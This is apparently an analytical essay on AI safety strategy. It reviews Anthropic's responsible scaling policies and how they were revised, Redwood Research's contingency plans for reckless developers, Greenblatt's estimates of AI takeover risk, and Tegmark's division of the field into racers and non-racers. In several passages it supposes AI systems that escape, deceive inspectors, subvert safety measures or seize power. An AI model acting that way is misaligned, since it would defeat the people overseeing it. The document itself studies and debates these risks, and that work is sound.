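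Most of their evidence came from private conversations, which nobody else can check. They also weakened their case by calling the behaviour lying. One commenter replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without being dishonest. That is a fair point about honesty, but if everyone who wants $20 campaigns for $15, legislators will still underestimate support for $20. Another commenter asked whether most people at the AI companies and at Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field, really did believe in a stop, since those who didn't were not hiding their views.

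In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023), who had worked on technical standards, compared the policies with risk management in other fields. In most dangerous industries, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates the likelihoods and adds safeguards until the total risk is low enough. US regulators, for example, require nuclear reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 a year. Anthropic judged it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world, which Campos noted might mean one in ten or one in a thousand. When he informally asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, they gave figures of up to 5%.

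Campos also attacked what he called the white knight clause, under which a company may race ahead because it trusts itself more than its rivals. He argued that such a clause "kills commitments" because every company considers itself the good one. Anthropic had only a weak version, but he worried that ARC was offering the idea to others.

Besides criticizing the policies as weak, Campos objected to their effect on governments. He thought the name "responsible scaling" implied that scaling had to continue. He expected companies to lobby for an undemanding version by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would be bad for international competition. He also expected lawmakers to accept it, because the difference between a strong policy and a weak one lies in details that are hard to judge. He wanted companies to call the documents "voluntary safety commitments" and to publish alongside them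 the measures that would be sufficient.

The two complaints call for different remedies. Better thresholds and tighter clauses would strengthen a weak policy, but they would not help if the problem was that lawmakers now had a respectable alternative to stopping. They might even make that problem worse, because a stronger policy is a more convincing alternative. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made a similar point in a comment on Campos's essay. He agreed that current policies were insufficient, but thought the real disagreement was over whether they would make good regulation easier or harder to get, a question Campos had covered in one short paragraph.

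### Three defences

Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, made the kind of public statement that Leahy and Alfour had demanded. He was then at Open Philanthropy and had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in the company. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI soon and on something like the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on more capable models, the chips to train them and better algorithms. The pause might last decades, with interruptions for small, careful steps forward.

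This supports part of the accusation, because a leading promoter of the policies did think the world should pause, and he wrote this only after several people had asked him to be explicit. It also shows that someone could promote the policies without hiding that view.

Karnofsky feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a bad one, so he did not campaign. A government might ban large training runs but leave chip production and algorithmic research alone. If the ban then lapsed, or developers found a way round it, progress could be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race could be more intense. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for training doubles every year and a ban lasts three years. When the ban ended, developers could use eight times as much computing power at once, without the two intermediate doublings that would otherwise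 have given them models to study. Pause advocates might also have lost credibility by then if nothing terrible had happened.

The argument works only against some kinds of pause. Karnofsky himself thought, with low confidence, that a US law against training runs above the current size would probably be good even if it did nothing about chips, because of the signal it would send. He opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel. A commenter on Christiano's defence of the policies also questioned the premise that accumulated hardware would drive a rebound, citing the research group AI Impacts, which had found no historical precedent for one. No government has imposed a pause on frontier training, so the prediction is still untested.

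Karnofsky argued that scaling policies could attract people who would never support an immediate pause. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can agree to stop if certain capabilities appear, because she doesn't expect them to appear soon. He admitted that governments might mistakenly think the policies were enough, but he thought this was unlikely to do much harm. He reasoned that lawmakers would treat the companies' own standards as a minimum if political support for regulation was strong, and that having standards with a conditional pause would be valuable if support was weak.

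In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) believed that the policies made effective regulation more likely, because they gave governments tested procedures to copy and made it easier to argue that serious precautions were necessary. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they made regulation harder. He estimated that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but conceded that people could reasonably refuse to call a company responsible if it still imposed a 1% risk of extinction. A commenter noticed that the essay, which also gave his view of a global pause, appeared on the same day as the complaint about his silence.

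Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) is the most optimistic of the three. Anyone who wants a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it, he argued, so they should get that condition written into a scaling policy. Companies find it easier to promise away possible future profits than to give up present ones. He then described how the policies might lead to safety:

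1. Companies promise to stop at certain capabilities and to resume only when they meet certain safety targets.
2. Governments see the system working and turn it into binding rules.
3. Researchers learn to inspect a model's internal workings well enough to tell whether it is deceiving them, and governments make passing such an inspection mandatory.
4. Any company whose model might be able to seize power, and which can't pass, has to stop scaling until it can.

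He presented this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast. One commenter replied that the competitive pressure driving scaling would also discourage a company from pausing "until" it believes things are safe and push it to resume quickly, so the limits had to come from outside the company.

### How the promise fared

For almost two and a half years, Anthropic kept a written commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included this public commitment in May 2025. The exceptions to the commitment changed sooner. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for GovAI by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, traces how a narrow emergency clause became the policy's central argument.

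| Version | Promise to pause | What competitors' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause whenever safeguards lag | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Kept | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Dropped as a general promise | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |

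In March 2025, two months before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define each level in advance.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies finished after newer models had come out. Second, the political climate had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to provide the safeguards for higher levels. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

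These rest on an argument about competition, which the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) spells out. If one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the poorest safeguards would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to carry out safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It had therefore not used the exception in the older policy, and instead rewrote the policy in advance.

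That is close to what Campos had predicted. He had doubted that companies would adopt ambitious policies without government intervention, and had warned that the white knight argument would override the commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) shows that Anthropic withdrew the promise when it began to look as if it would have to keep it. Karnofsky, who had by then joined the company and led work on the new version, wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required protection ready by then except a pause, possibly of years, or something equivalent, and he did not think Anthropic should slow down like that.

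Karnofsky also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policies, and that he did not believe any frontier company would make one because of such a document. METR's original proposal did suggest escape clauses, and his own writing in 2023 had emphasized consensus and regulation. But Anthropic had advertised the pause to the British government as the policy's most notable feature. A commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had told him that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get this impression. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. A comment on his essay quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in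 the policy.

Although weaker in some ways, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Campos had asked for nearly this in 2023. The change removes some of the false comfort he complained about, since a lawmaker who compares the two can see that the company's own plans fall short of its recommendations. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, but came to think it better to admit constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. They worried, though, that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

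One of the remaining promises resembles Plan C. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026 the company added that it might consider pausing in other cases, but it did not promise to.

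The defenders were right about some of the benefits, though these don't answer the charge about lawmakers. Karnofsky credits the policy with forcing many departments to cooperate on making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he doubts would otherwise have happened. He is an insider with a stake in the company, and he was unsure whether the result justified the effort. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by Williams and Freund's count, 11 companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

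### What entered the law

Governments took up the idea quickly, with Britain's already recommending "responsible capability scaling" in 2023. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have since drawn on the companies' frameworks. According to Anthropic, all three began to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. This supports Christiano's prediction that voluntary policies would lead to regulation. The companies had shown that such frameworks were practical, and the new rules require similar ones. It also supports Hubinger's expectation, contrary to Campos, that opportunities to legislate would keep arising.

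California and New York did not set a capability level at which every developer must stop, the provision Hubinger's theory most needed. The European code comes nearer. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2026 essay pointed to the code's Measure 4.2, under which developers may proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. The commenter asked how this differed from regulation that would have made Anthropic keep its promise to pause. It differs because the developer makes that determination under its own framework, which it can revise. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, and the new rules did not prevent it from dropping the promise. A commenter who appears to be Hubinger concedes that his original theory depended on the policies becoming the stronger kind of regulation, and says this is now "extremely unlikely".

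Karnofsky's prediction was less accurate. He had expected the policies to serve as a minimum if political support was strong, and to be worth having for their conditional pauses if it was weak. Support was weak, at least in Washington, and Anthropic gave up the conditional pause. The laws that passed mainly require companies to write and publish a framework, much as Campos had feared when he wrote that lawmakers would settle for the less demanding version.

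It is harder to establish whether lawmakers would have done more without the policies. California's SB 1047 failed after a campaign that relied on fear of China, which did not depend on scaling policies. In the discussion of Karnofsky's essay, a critic who in 2023 had wanted to push directly for a slowdown estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety went instead into testing models and drafting conditional commitments. Others thought the estimate was too high, and a METR employee replied that only two or three of METR's staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs.

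Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson from the same years. He argued that politicians had shown some interest in conditional rules and almost none in an immediate slowdown, so the record was worse for advocates of pausing now. The critic answered that political will was about what he had expected, or slightly higher. Another commenter objected that companies can influence political will, and that Amodei could raise it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. They disagreed about how much the policies lowered the chance of coordination, the quantity *d* in the formula for when publishing does net harm. The laws that passed don't resolve this, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without company policies to copy.

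## Redwood Research's plans for developers with little will to be safe

The scaling policies came from companies at least willing to promise caution. In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published *Ten people on the inside*, a blog post about what a few worried employees could do at a company with no real interest in the problem. Nine months later, his colleague Greenblatt ranked plans by political will and put the one for such a company near the bottom. Few contingency plans expect less of developers, so these two are a good place to look for the harm that critics describe.

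Shlegeris sorts the situations a safety planner might face by how rushed and how reasonable the developer is:

- In the "safety case" regime, the developer is careful enough that AI would pose minimal risk if everyone behaved the same way. Shlegeris takes this to mean a chance below 1% that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and below 5% even if a model tries hard to subvert the safety measures.
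- A rushed reasonable developer cares about the risk but is in too much of a hurry to work carefully or err on the side of caution.
- A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an existential war, the developer is fighting an enemy whose victory it would consider as bad as an AI takeover, so it accepts far more risk.

Shlegeris finds the safety-case standard a useful hypothetical, but he thinks competition will probably keep developers from meeting it. His post is about one kind of rushed unreasonable developer, a company that occasionally talks about the risks of AGI but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten people on its staff do.

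Those ten have the same jobs as the staff of a responsible developer. They can gather concrete evidence of danger, which might increase political will. They can also put safety measures in place and try to produce a model that people would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. But they have little influence, and in Shlegeris's view their only leverage is being less trouble to keep than to fire. Whatever they introduce must use few resources and require almost nothing of their colleagues, who would otherwise undo it.

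Shlegeris calls this situation "scarily plausible" and considers two versions. If the careless company is clearly ahead, responsible companies that lag behind should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could adopt over reducing the risk from their own AIs. If it is one of several equals, its ten worried employees should concentrate on keeping it from causing a catastrophe and leave research that benefits everyone to people at other companies. In both versions, there will be many more worried people outside the company than inside, so he wants outsiders to prepare techniques in advance that take few resources to use.

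He thought it pretty likely that, if powerful AI arrived soon, at least some competing companies would show no more will than this. He also worried that too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* gives another reason not to depend on such assumptions. It lists eight conditions behind Google's safety plan of April 2025, which it describes as the best from any frontier company, and points out that the plan fails if any one of them does. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held.

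### Doubts about what ten people could achieve

Most of the criticism in the comments on Shlegeris's post is about feasibility. Shlegeris had imagined the team getting 3% of the company's computing power. One commenter, apparently Greenblatt, whom the post credits with helping to develop many of its ideas, explained that a proportional share for ten people out of about a thousand researchers would be 1%, and that he had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure. He argued that the team could get more than its share by justifying some of its projects to managers on other grounds. For example, it might train a model to give forecasts or advice.

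A commenter called Rohin, who had worked at Google, also started from 1% but went down to 0.3%, reasoning that a safety team needs less computing power than the teams that build more capable models, and that an unreasonable company would value its safety work less than its other research. Another commenter compared the 3% with OpenAI's promise, later withdrawn, to give its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had at the time, spread over four years. That was 5% of the original stock per year, or 2.5% of the company's total once the total had doubled, so a reckless company that gave 3% would be giving a larger share than OpenAI had promised.

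The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but Rohin didn't think the difference mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. His larger objection was that almost everything useful affects other people's work, since even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting them. Someone, apparently Shlegeris, replied that Rohin was generalizing too much from Google, whose production systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI used inside the company. The same person conceded that some of the ten would need political savvy that is rare among AI safety people. Rohin saw no reason to assume the group would be so well chosen, since a real company might have ten more or less random safety researchers.

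Other commenters described how the company could shut the team out. Managers might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they see them as troublemakers. If AI does most of the work, leaders could run the decisive project with a small trusted group and tell nobody else. The company might also forbid the team to publish evidence of danger, although it might distrust the same evidence if it came from outside.

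That last problem points to a conflict in Shlegeris's plan. Evidence raises political will only if it reaches people outside the company, but the company will tolerate the team only if the team causes no trouble. One commenter suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks, which would get the evidence out but could also lead the company to stop tolerating the team. The three jobs are compatible at a responsible developer, but at a reckless one the team may have to choose between getting evidence out and implementing safety measures.

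### What Greenblatt's numbers imply

Greenblatt's Plan D covers a similar situation to Shlegeris's post. The team gets as much safety research as it can out of the company's AIs and prepares for a plausibly safe "handoff", when people let AI systems take over the work. Plans that assume more will to be safe allow a better handoff. Plan A leaves time for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in capability, while Plan C may end in a fast and possibly "janky" handoff.

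In October 2025 Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D, and 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone works on the problem. He has since become less optimistic about Plan A. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, gives Greenblatt's newer estimates as roughly 19% for Plan A and 45% for Plan D.

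Ryan Greenblatt thinks that a reckless company with a small safety team, the situation Plan D is meant for, has almost an even chance of leading to an AI takeover, so he clearly doesn't consider Plan D acceptable. He still concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical role.

Someone can consistently prefer one world and work on another if the preferred world is hard to bring about. To use invented numbers, suppose Plan D has an even chance of being the world we get, and a year of someone's work could either raise the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan D by 0.1 percentage points through advocacy, or lower the risk within Plan D by 0.1 points through safety work. The safety work would reduce the total risk by 0.05 points, while the advocacy would reduce it by 0.038 points by the original figures. If the advocacy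 were twice as effective, it would reduce the risk by 0.076 points and be the better use of the year. Greenblatt's advice therefore depends on how easily people can change political will, which his estimates of takeover risk do not measure.

The CeSIA essay criticizes this part of Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed when people can work to change it. This is a little unfair as a description of the two posts, since Greenblatt's Plan E is mainly about raising will and Shlegeris mentions raising will as a reason to gather evidence, but it is a fair criticism of their emphasis. The essay estimates that US AI governance employs 3.6 researchers for every advocate and argues for at least as many advocates as researchers. Its author runs an organization that does advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

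The essay also quotes Shlegeris in support. He had come to think that about forty measures, none of which seemed that hard, would probably remove much of the misalignment problem, but he had also become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies had the time or appetite for. The essay accepts this assessment and argues for demanding the measures by law, whereas Shlegeris sees it as a reason to work on measures so undemanding that even a company with no appetite for them will put up with them. Greenblatt was among the people who gave feedback on the essay.

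Greenblatt's figures also imply that someone who doubts the ten employees could achieve much should give more weight to the argument about norms, though the doubters in the comments did not draw this conclusion. If Plan A stands for coordination and Plan D for a race in the formula for when publishing does net harm, *a* is 0.93 and *c* is 0.55. Suppose the chance of coordination, *p*, is 0.1. If publishing plans for the ten employees lowers the risk in a race by five percentage points, *p* would have to fall by 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.38, or about 0.12, to cancel the benefit. That is more than the whole of *p*, so the plans would be worth publishing even if they ended any chance of coordination. If the doubters are right and the plans lower the risk by only one point, a fall of about 0.024, or a quarter of the chance of coordination, would cancel the benefit. With the newer figure for Plan A, the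 chance would have to fall by about a third.

### Whether safety staff should stay

A commenter asked Shlegeris whether his post implied that fewer safety staff should quit leading companies in protest. He answered that most of the people he knew who had left over their company's lack of caution did so because they found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, not really in protest. He usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would already try to implement reasonable safety techniques that one more would add much less.

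This started an argument about why people had left. A commenter, Zac, thought that only one or two had quit to protest against poor safety policies, and that none of them had considered staying a viable option. Someone else counted about six who had publicly criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced they were leaving. One former OpenAI employee then said that he had left partly because he found its leaders untrustworthy, and that poor safety policies had not been a significant factor. He added that many policies that he and other safety people had pushed were mostly "kayfabe", a wrestling term for staged conflict that everyone treats as real, meaning that they were valuable mainly as costly signals.

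Greenblatt's estimates give a rough idea of what a resignation would have to achieve. The risk is 30 percentage points lower under Plan D than under Plan E. If the ten employees accounted for the whole difference and contributed equally, the departure of one would raise the risk from 45% to 48%. To offset that, the resignation would need about a 7% chance of bringing about Plan A, which is high for one person's protest. But a company that tolerates ten worried employees is probably more careful in other ways. If the team accounted for only ten of the 30 points, a chance of under 3% would be enough.

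That comparison assumes that people who stay keep quiet, but they could also speak up. The CeSIA essay recommends that employees sign public statements, put their dissent on record when their company weakens a safety pledge, and in some cases resign in public protest. Public criticism would be hard for the team in Shlegeris's post, which must avoid annoying anyone. That advice is the part of the post that could most plausibly harm coordination. A reader could ignore it and follow the rest, at some risk of being fired.

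### The missing objection

None of the commenters on *Ten people on the inside* accused Shlegeris of making reckless companies seem acceptable. The closest was one who respected the people who had quit, since leaving "does send a valuable message", but also thought it very valuable to have safety-conscious people inside. Zac and Rohin asked whether the plan would work. The CeSIA essay objects to the emphasis and the allocation of people, and its author would rather see more advocacy than fewer plans.

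The normalization claim can still be made against the post, and it is strongest as a point about bargaining. Employers who learn the least that worried employees can work with also learn how little they need to offer. Shlegeris describes a safety team that needs few resources, doesn't slow anyone down, and stays when the company ignores its main concern, which would suit a careless manager very well. Suppose a company would have given its safety staff 5% of its computing power to avoid a wave of resignations. If its managers read that thoughtful people recommend staying for 3%, and that others think 0.3% is enough to be useful, they have less reason to offer 5%.

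This objection is weak for the company in Shlegeris's scenario, where ten employees out of a thousand have almost no bargaining power to lose, but stronger for a developer that still cares what its safety staff think and might become less reasonable if it could ignore them without consequence. Shlegeris did not present his scenario as a standard for such developers, and he limited his advice about staying to companies with very few safety staff. There is no sign that any company cut a safety budget because of the post.

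The post would not work well as the excuse for going full speed that Herd worried about in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, because the post's plan assumes that the company is behaving badly. An executive who cited the post to defend their company would be comparing the company to a rushed unreasonable developer. The executive could more easily cite the company's safety team, and companies had safety teams long before January 2025.

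### What survives a summary

The usual reply to the normalization claim is that the plan's author openly says a race is bad. Shlegeris does so with words such as "scarily", "unreasonable" and "irresponsible", although his post does not call for governments to stop the companies it describes. In July 2026, Greenblatt stated an explicit preference for a slowdown as a co-author of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project said it called the scenario "Plan A" because it was "a recommendation, not a prediction". However, most people who hear of a plan will hear of it second-hand, so it matters whether summaries include such statements.

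An online bibliography carries AI-generated abstracts of both Redwood posts. The abstract of Greenblatt's post describes all five plans and gives the range of takeover risk, but mentions no preference among them. It ends by saying that efforts "should primarily target advancing Plans C and D". Greenblatt meant that people should work to make the scenarios those plans cover safer, but someone who read only the abstract could think he wanted to bring those scenarios about.

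The abstract of Shlegeris's post preserves more of his disapproval. It mentions the company's disregard for misalignment and repeats the phrase "rushed unreasonable developers". But it omits the word "scarily" and his reason for gathering evidence, which was to increase political will. Shlegeris wrote that the ten people could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful about it. The abstract drops that condition and says such groups could do so even with minimal resources. Each change is minor, but they all make the situation sound more manageable than he thought it was.

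Disapproval of the developer lasted best where it was part of a name. It is hard to summarize Shlegeris's post at any length without calling the developer unreasonable, whereas "Plan D" could describe any fallback option. On Redwood's blog, the subtitle "A scary scenario that's worth planning for" also conveys disapproval, and it stays with the title when someone shares the post. Like Campos's complaint about the name "responsible scaling", this suggests that a contingency plan's name can convey disapproval more effectively than a paragraph of disclaimers. Greenblatt's lettering implies a ranking, since most people know that a Plan D is what remains when better plans have failed, but it doesn't show that his Plan D carries a 45% risk of takeover.

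Two machine-written abstracts are weak evidence about human readers, and the CeSIA essay shows a person taking away something quite different. Its author read the steep fall in risk from Plan D to Plan A in Greenblatt's ranking as an argument for more political will, and used the figures to urge researchers to move into advocacy. This retelling kept the top tier. The essay also shows how hard it is to correct a retelling. It first reported a fall in risk from 45% to 7%, a cut of about 84%. After Greenblatt's estimate changed, the author added a note and a footnote with the new figures, which imply a cut of about 58%, but the main text still has the old ones.

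Readers evidently remember the parts of a plan they can use. An advocate remembers the difference between Plan A and Plan D, and an engineer looking for a job may remember the idea that ten people are much better than none. Mowshowitz made a related point about the Axios report on *AI 2040*, which he thought was not technically wrong but so short that it invited an obvious misreading. A disclaimer helps critics who want to know what the author believes, but readers who want to know what to do have little use for it and easily forget it.

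Even if the disclaimer survives, it rebuts the accusation that the author approves of racing but not the claim that plans lead people to expect a race. Greenblatt can say that he wants Plan A and that most effort should go into C and D, but a reader who believes both statements learns that a well-informed expert expects coordination to fail, or at least thinks success too unlikely to make it the first priority. Perceptions could shift while attitudes stayed the same, as happened after the Supreme Court's marriage ruling. An engineer could share Greenblatt's regret about the race and still become surer that it will happen. Greenblatt could avoid this only by keeping quiet about his forecast, which would mislead the people he is trying to help.

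The risk estimates might work against the expectation of a race by making racing look dangerous, though few officials will have read either post. In the assurance game described earlier, a state that puts the chance of losing control at 75%, Greenblatt's figure for Plan E, should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 42% likely to do the same. At Plan D's 45%, the threshold rises to about 62%. A state that thought its rival was 50% likely to hold back would therefore hold back if it expected no safety work (Plan E) and race if it expected ten good people at each company (Plan D).

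## Max Tegmark's division of AI safety into racers and non-racers

In October 2025, the month Greenblatt published his ranking, Max Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, that people in AI safety had increasingly split into those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and those who do not want to race. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just organized a public statement against superintelligence. His division came close to accusing everyone who plans for a race of siding with reckless companies, though nobody made that accusation against the Redwood posts.

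### A statement that separates the camps

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Bloomberg reported the launch on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

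The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His claim counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of racing.

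The statement is less strict than the word "prohibition" suggests. Russell, who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and said it was not a ban "in the usual sense". In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, Mowshowitz placed it between two statements from 2023. One was the Future of Life Institute's call to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The other, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no particular policy. Tegmark invited the heads of all the US frontier developers to sign the new statement, and none did. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* points out that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and that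 Dario Amodei had wished for more time.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that stopping superintelligence would require a global organization with essentially unchecked power. He disliked the "until proven safe" condition even more than the ban, because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor".

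### Why plan authors land among the racers

Tegmark's Camp A typically argues that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, and that its own company or country should therefore build it first. Camp B argues that racing is bad because it could end in loss of control, tyranny or extinction. Tegmark adds that Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines.

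People who write contingency plans usually share Camp A's doubt that anyone will stop the race, since otherwise they would have little reason to plan for it. Most do not share Camp A's wish to win, though Plan C's reliance on a safety-minded company being ahead is close to it. Tegmark also associates voluntary commitments with Camp A, and the scaling policies of 2023 were voluntary. Because he offers only two camps, a planner who says little in public about stopping the race ends up in Camp A by default.

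Tegmark also wrote that the statement "conveniently separates the two groups", but the people who signed don't divide that way. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which later published *AI 2040* with its race branches, signed the statement and called it basically common sense. Alexander, who defended Plan C a year later, argued against Ball that a statement of values can be worth making before anyone knows how to implement it. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* noted that readers could sign and keep trying to build superintelligence safely.

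A signature shows whether someone wants a prohibition, but not what they think a company should do while there is none, which is all a contingency plan covers. Kokotajlo could therefore count as Camp B because of his signature and still help to plan for a race.

The view that ties planners to Camp A, that the race is very hard to stop, is open to dispute. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what the difficulty is and observed that four of the people apparently yielding to the pressure of the race are themselves warning of a huge and imminent risk. A commenter on Tegmark's post cited China's arms race in private tutoring, driven by each family's fear of falling behind the others. According to the commenter's quick online research, the number of tutoring businesses and their revenue fell by about 80% when the government banned for-profit tutoring in 2021. The example shows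 that a determined government can end a race among its own citizens, but it is weaker evidence about a race between governments, which nobody has the power to ban.

### Two plans in place of two camps

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* replies to Tegmark. Its author shared his pessimism about alignment and was leaving technical research to work for an international stop, but thought the talk of camps was counterproductive. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even in a race. People who expect disaster from a race will tend to work on Plan 1, and those who think a little safety effort would help a lot will tend to work on Plan 2, but each can be glad that somebody is working on the other.

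The author set a demanding test for anyone who opposes Plan 1. They must think that stopping the race would be worse than the default outcome without coordination. It isn't enough to prefer a later agreement, made once smarter AIs can help with safety research, or to prefer that the US use its whole lead on safety. The author called this last option, which is close to Plan C, an optimistic alternative, and thought it would be hard to argue that even this is better than a stop.

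The post gives no figures for its claim that Plan 2 gets far more money. In a footnote, the author excludes much AI policy work from Plan 1 on the grounds that it hardly affects extinction risk. The author was unsure whether Open Philanthropy opposed Plan 1 or was just uncomfortable going beyond respectable opinion. The person who shared Tegmark's post on the Effective Altruism Forum complained, also without figures, that the vast majority of the movement's money was on the wrong side. A commenter on LessWrong answered a similar complaint by pointing out that Open Philanthropy funds public education and work that could lead to international agreements, as well as technical research.

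Head counts are easier to find than budgets. The 2026 estimate of 3.6 US governance researchers for every advocate excludes technical researchers, so it doesn't directly measure the balance between Plan 1 and Plan 2. Advocacy has gained some funding since the exchange. For example, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026.

A commenter on the post argued that the choice between the plans should depend more on how neglected each is than on how likely each is to work. This could follow from diminishing returns, for example if each doubling of a plan's budget adds the same amount of value. In that case, if a donor thinks Plan 2 is three times as promising as Plan 1 but it already receives ten times as much money, an extra dollar does about three times as much good in Plan 1 (10 divided by 3). If Plan 2 received only twice as much,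 the dollar would do more good there. The argument for moving money therefore depends on the plans' relative funding, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

### How colleagues could keep planners quiet

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes another way preparing for a race might help normalize it. The author calls the sincere planners Type 2 and the status-seekers who have talked themselves into racing Type 3. When somebody asks Type 3 people to support a stop, they find a reason to refuse, and their Type 2 colleagues pick up this reluctance through "conformity and belief osmosis".

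On this account, the planner's colleagues influence what she is willing to say, and her silence then influences what everyone else thinks experts believe. This can happen even if the plan's text is impeccable and no outsider reads it, so the argument differs from the charge that a published plan makes racing look acceptable to its readers. Leahy and Alfour had complained about the same silence in 2023, but they blamed political calculation. If conformity is the cause, a disclaimer in a plan will do little good, because the planner has to say in front of her colleagues that she wants a stop.

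Conformity could hide majority support for an international stop. Suppose 70 of the 100 members of a research community privately favor one. Five will sign a statement whatever the others do, ten will sign once five others have, 20 once 20 others have, and 35 once 50 others have. Five sign, then ten more, and the signing stops at 15. An outsider would conclude that few of these experts want a stop. But if all 70 privately promised to sign on those conditions, whoever collected the promises could publish all 70 names at once, because every condition would be met.

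Tegmark offered to do something similar for company employees. He asked those who feared a backlash to tell him they would sign if 5, 10 or some other number of their colleagues did. One person at a leading company had told him that only fear for his career kept him from signing.

That anecdote is more about employers than conformity. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* has better evidence of conformity. It gives a first-hand account of circulating a statement supporting a ban among technical safety researchers, mostly outside the frontier developers. Some declined to sign even though they agreed with the statement's view. Fear of an employer is less likely to explain their refusal. But they also had objections, which the post tries to answer, and some may have thought signing was a bad tactic.

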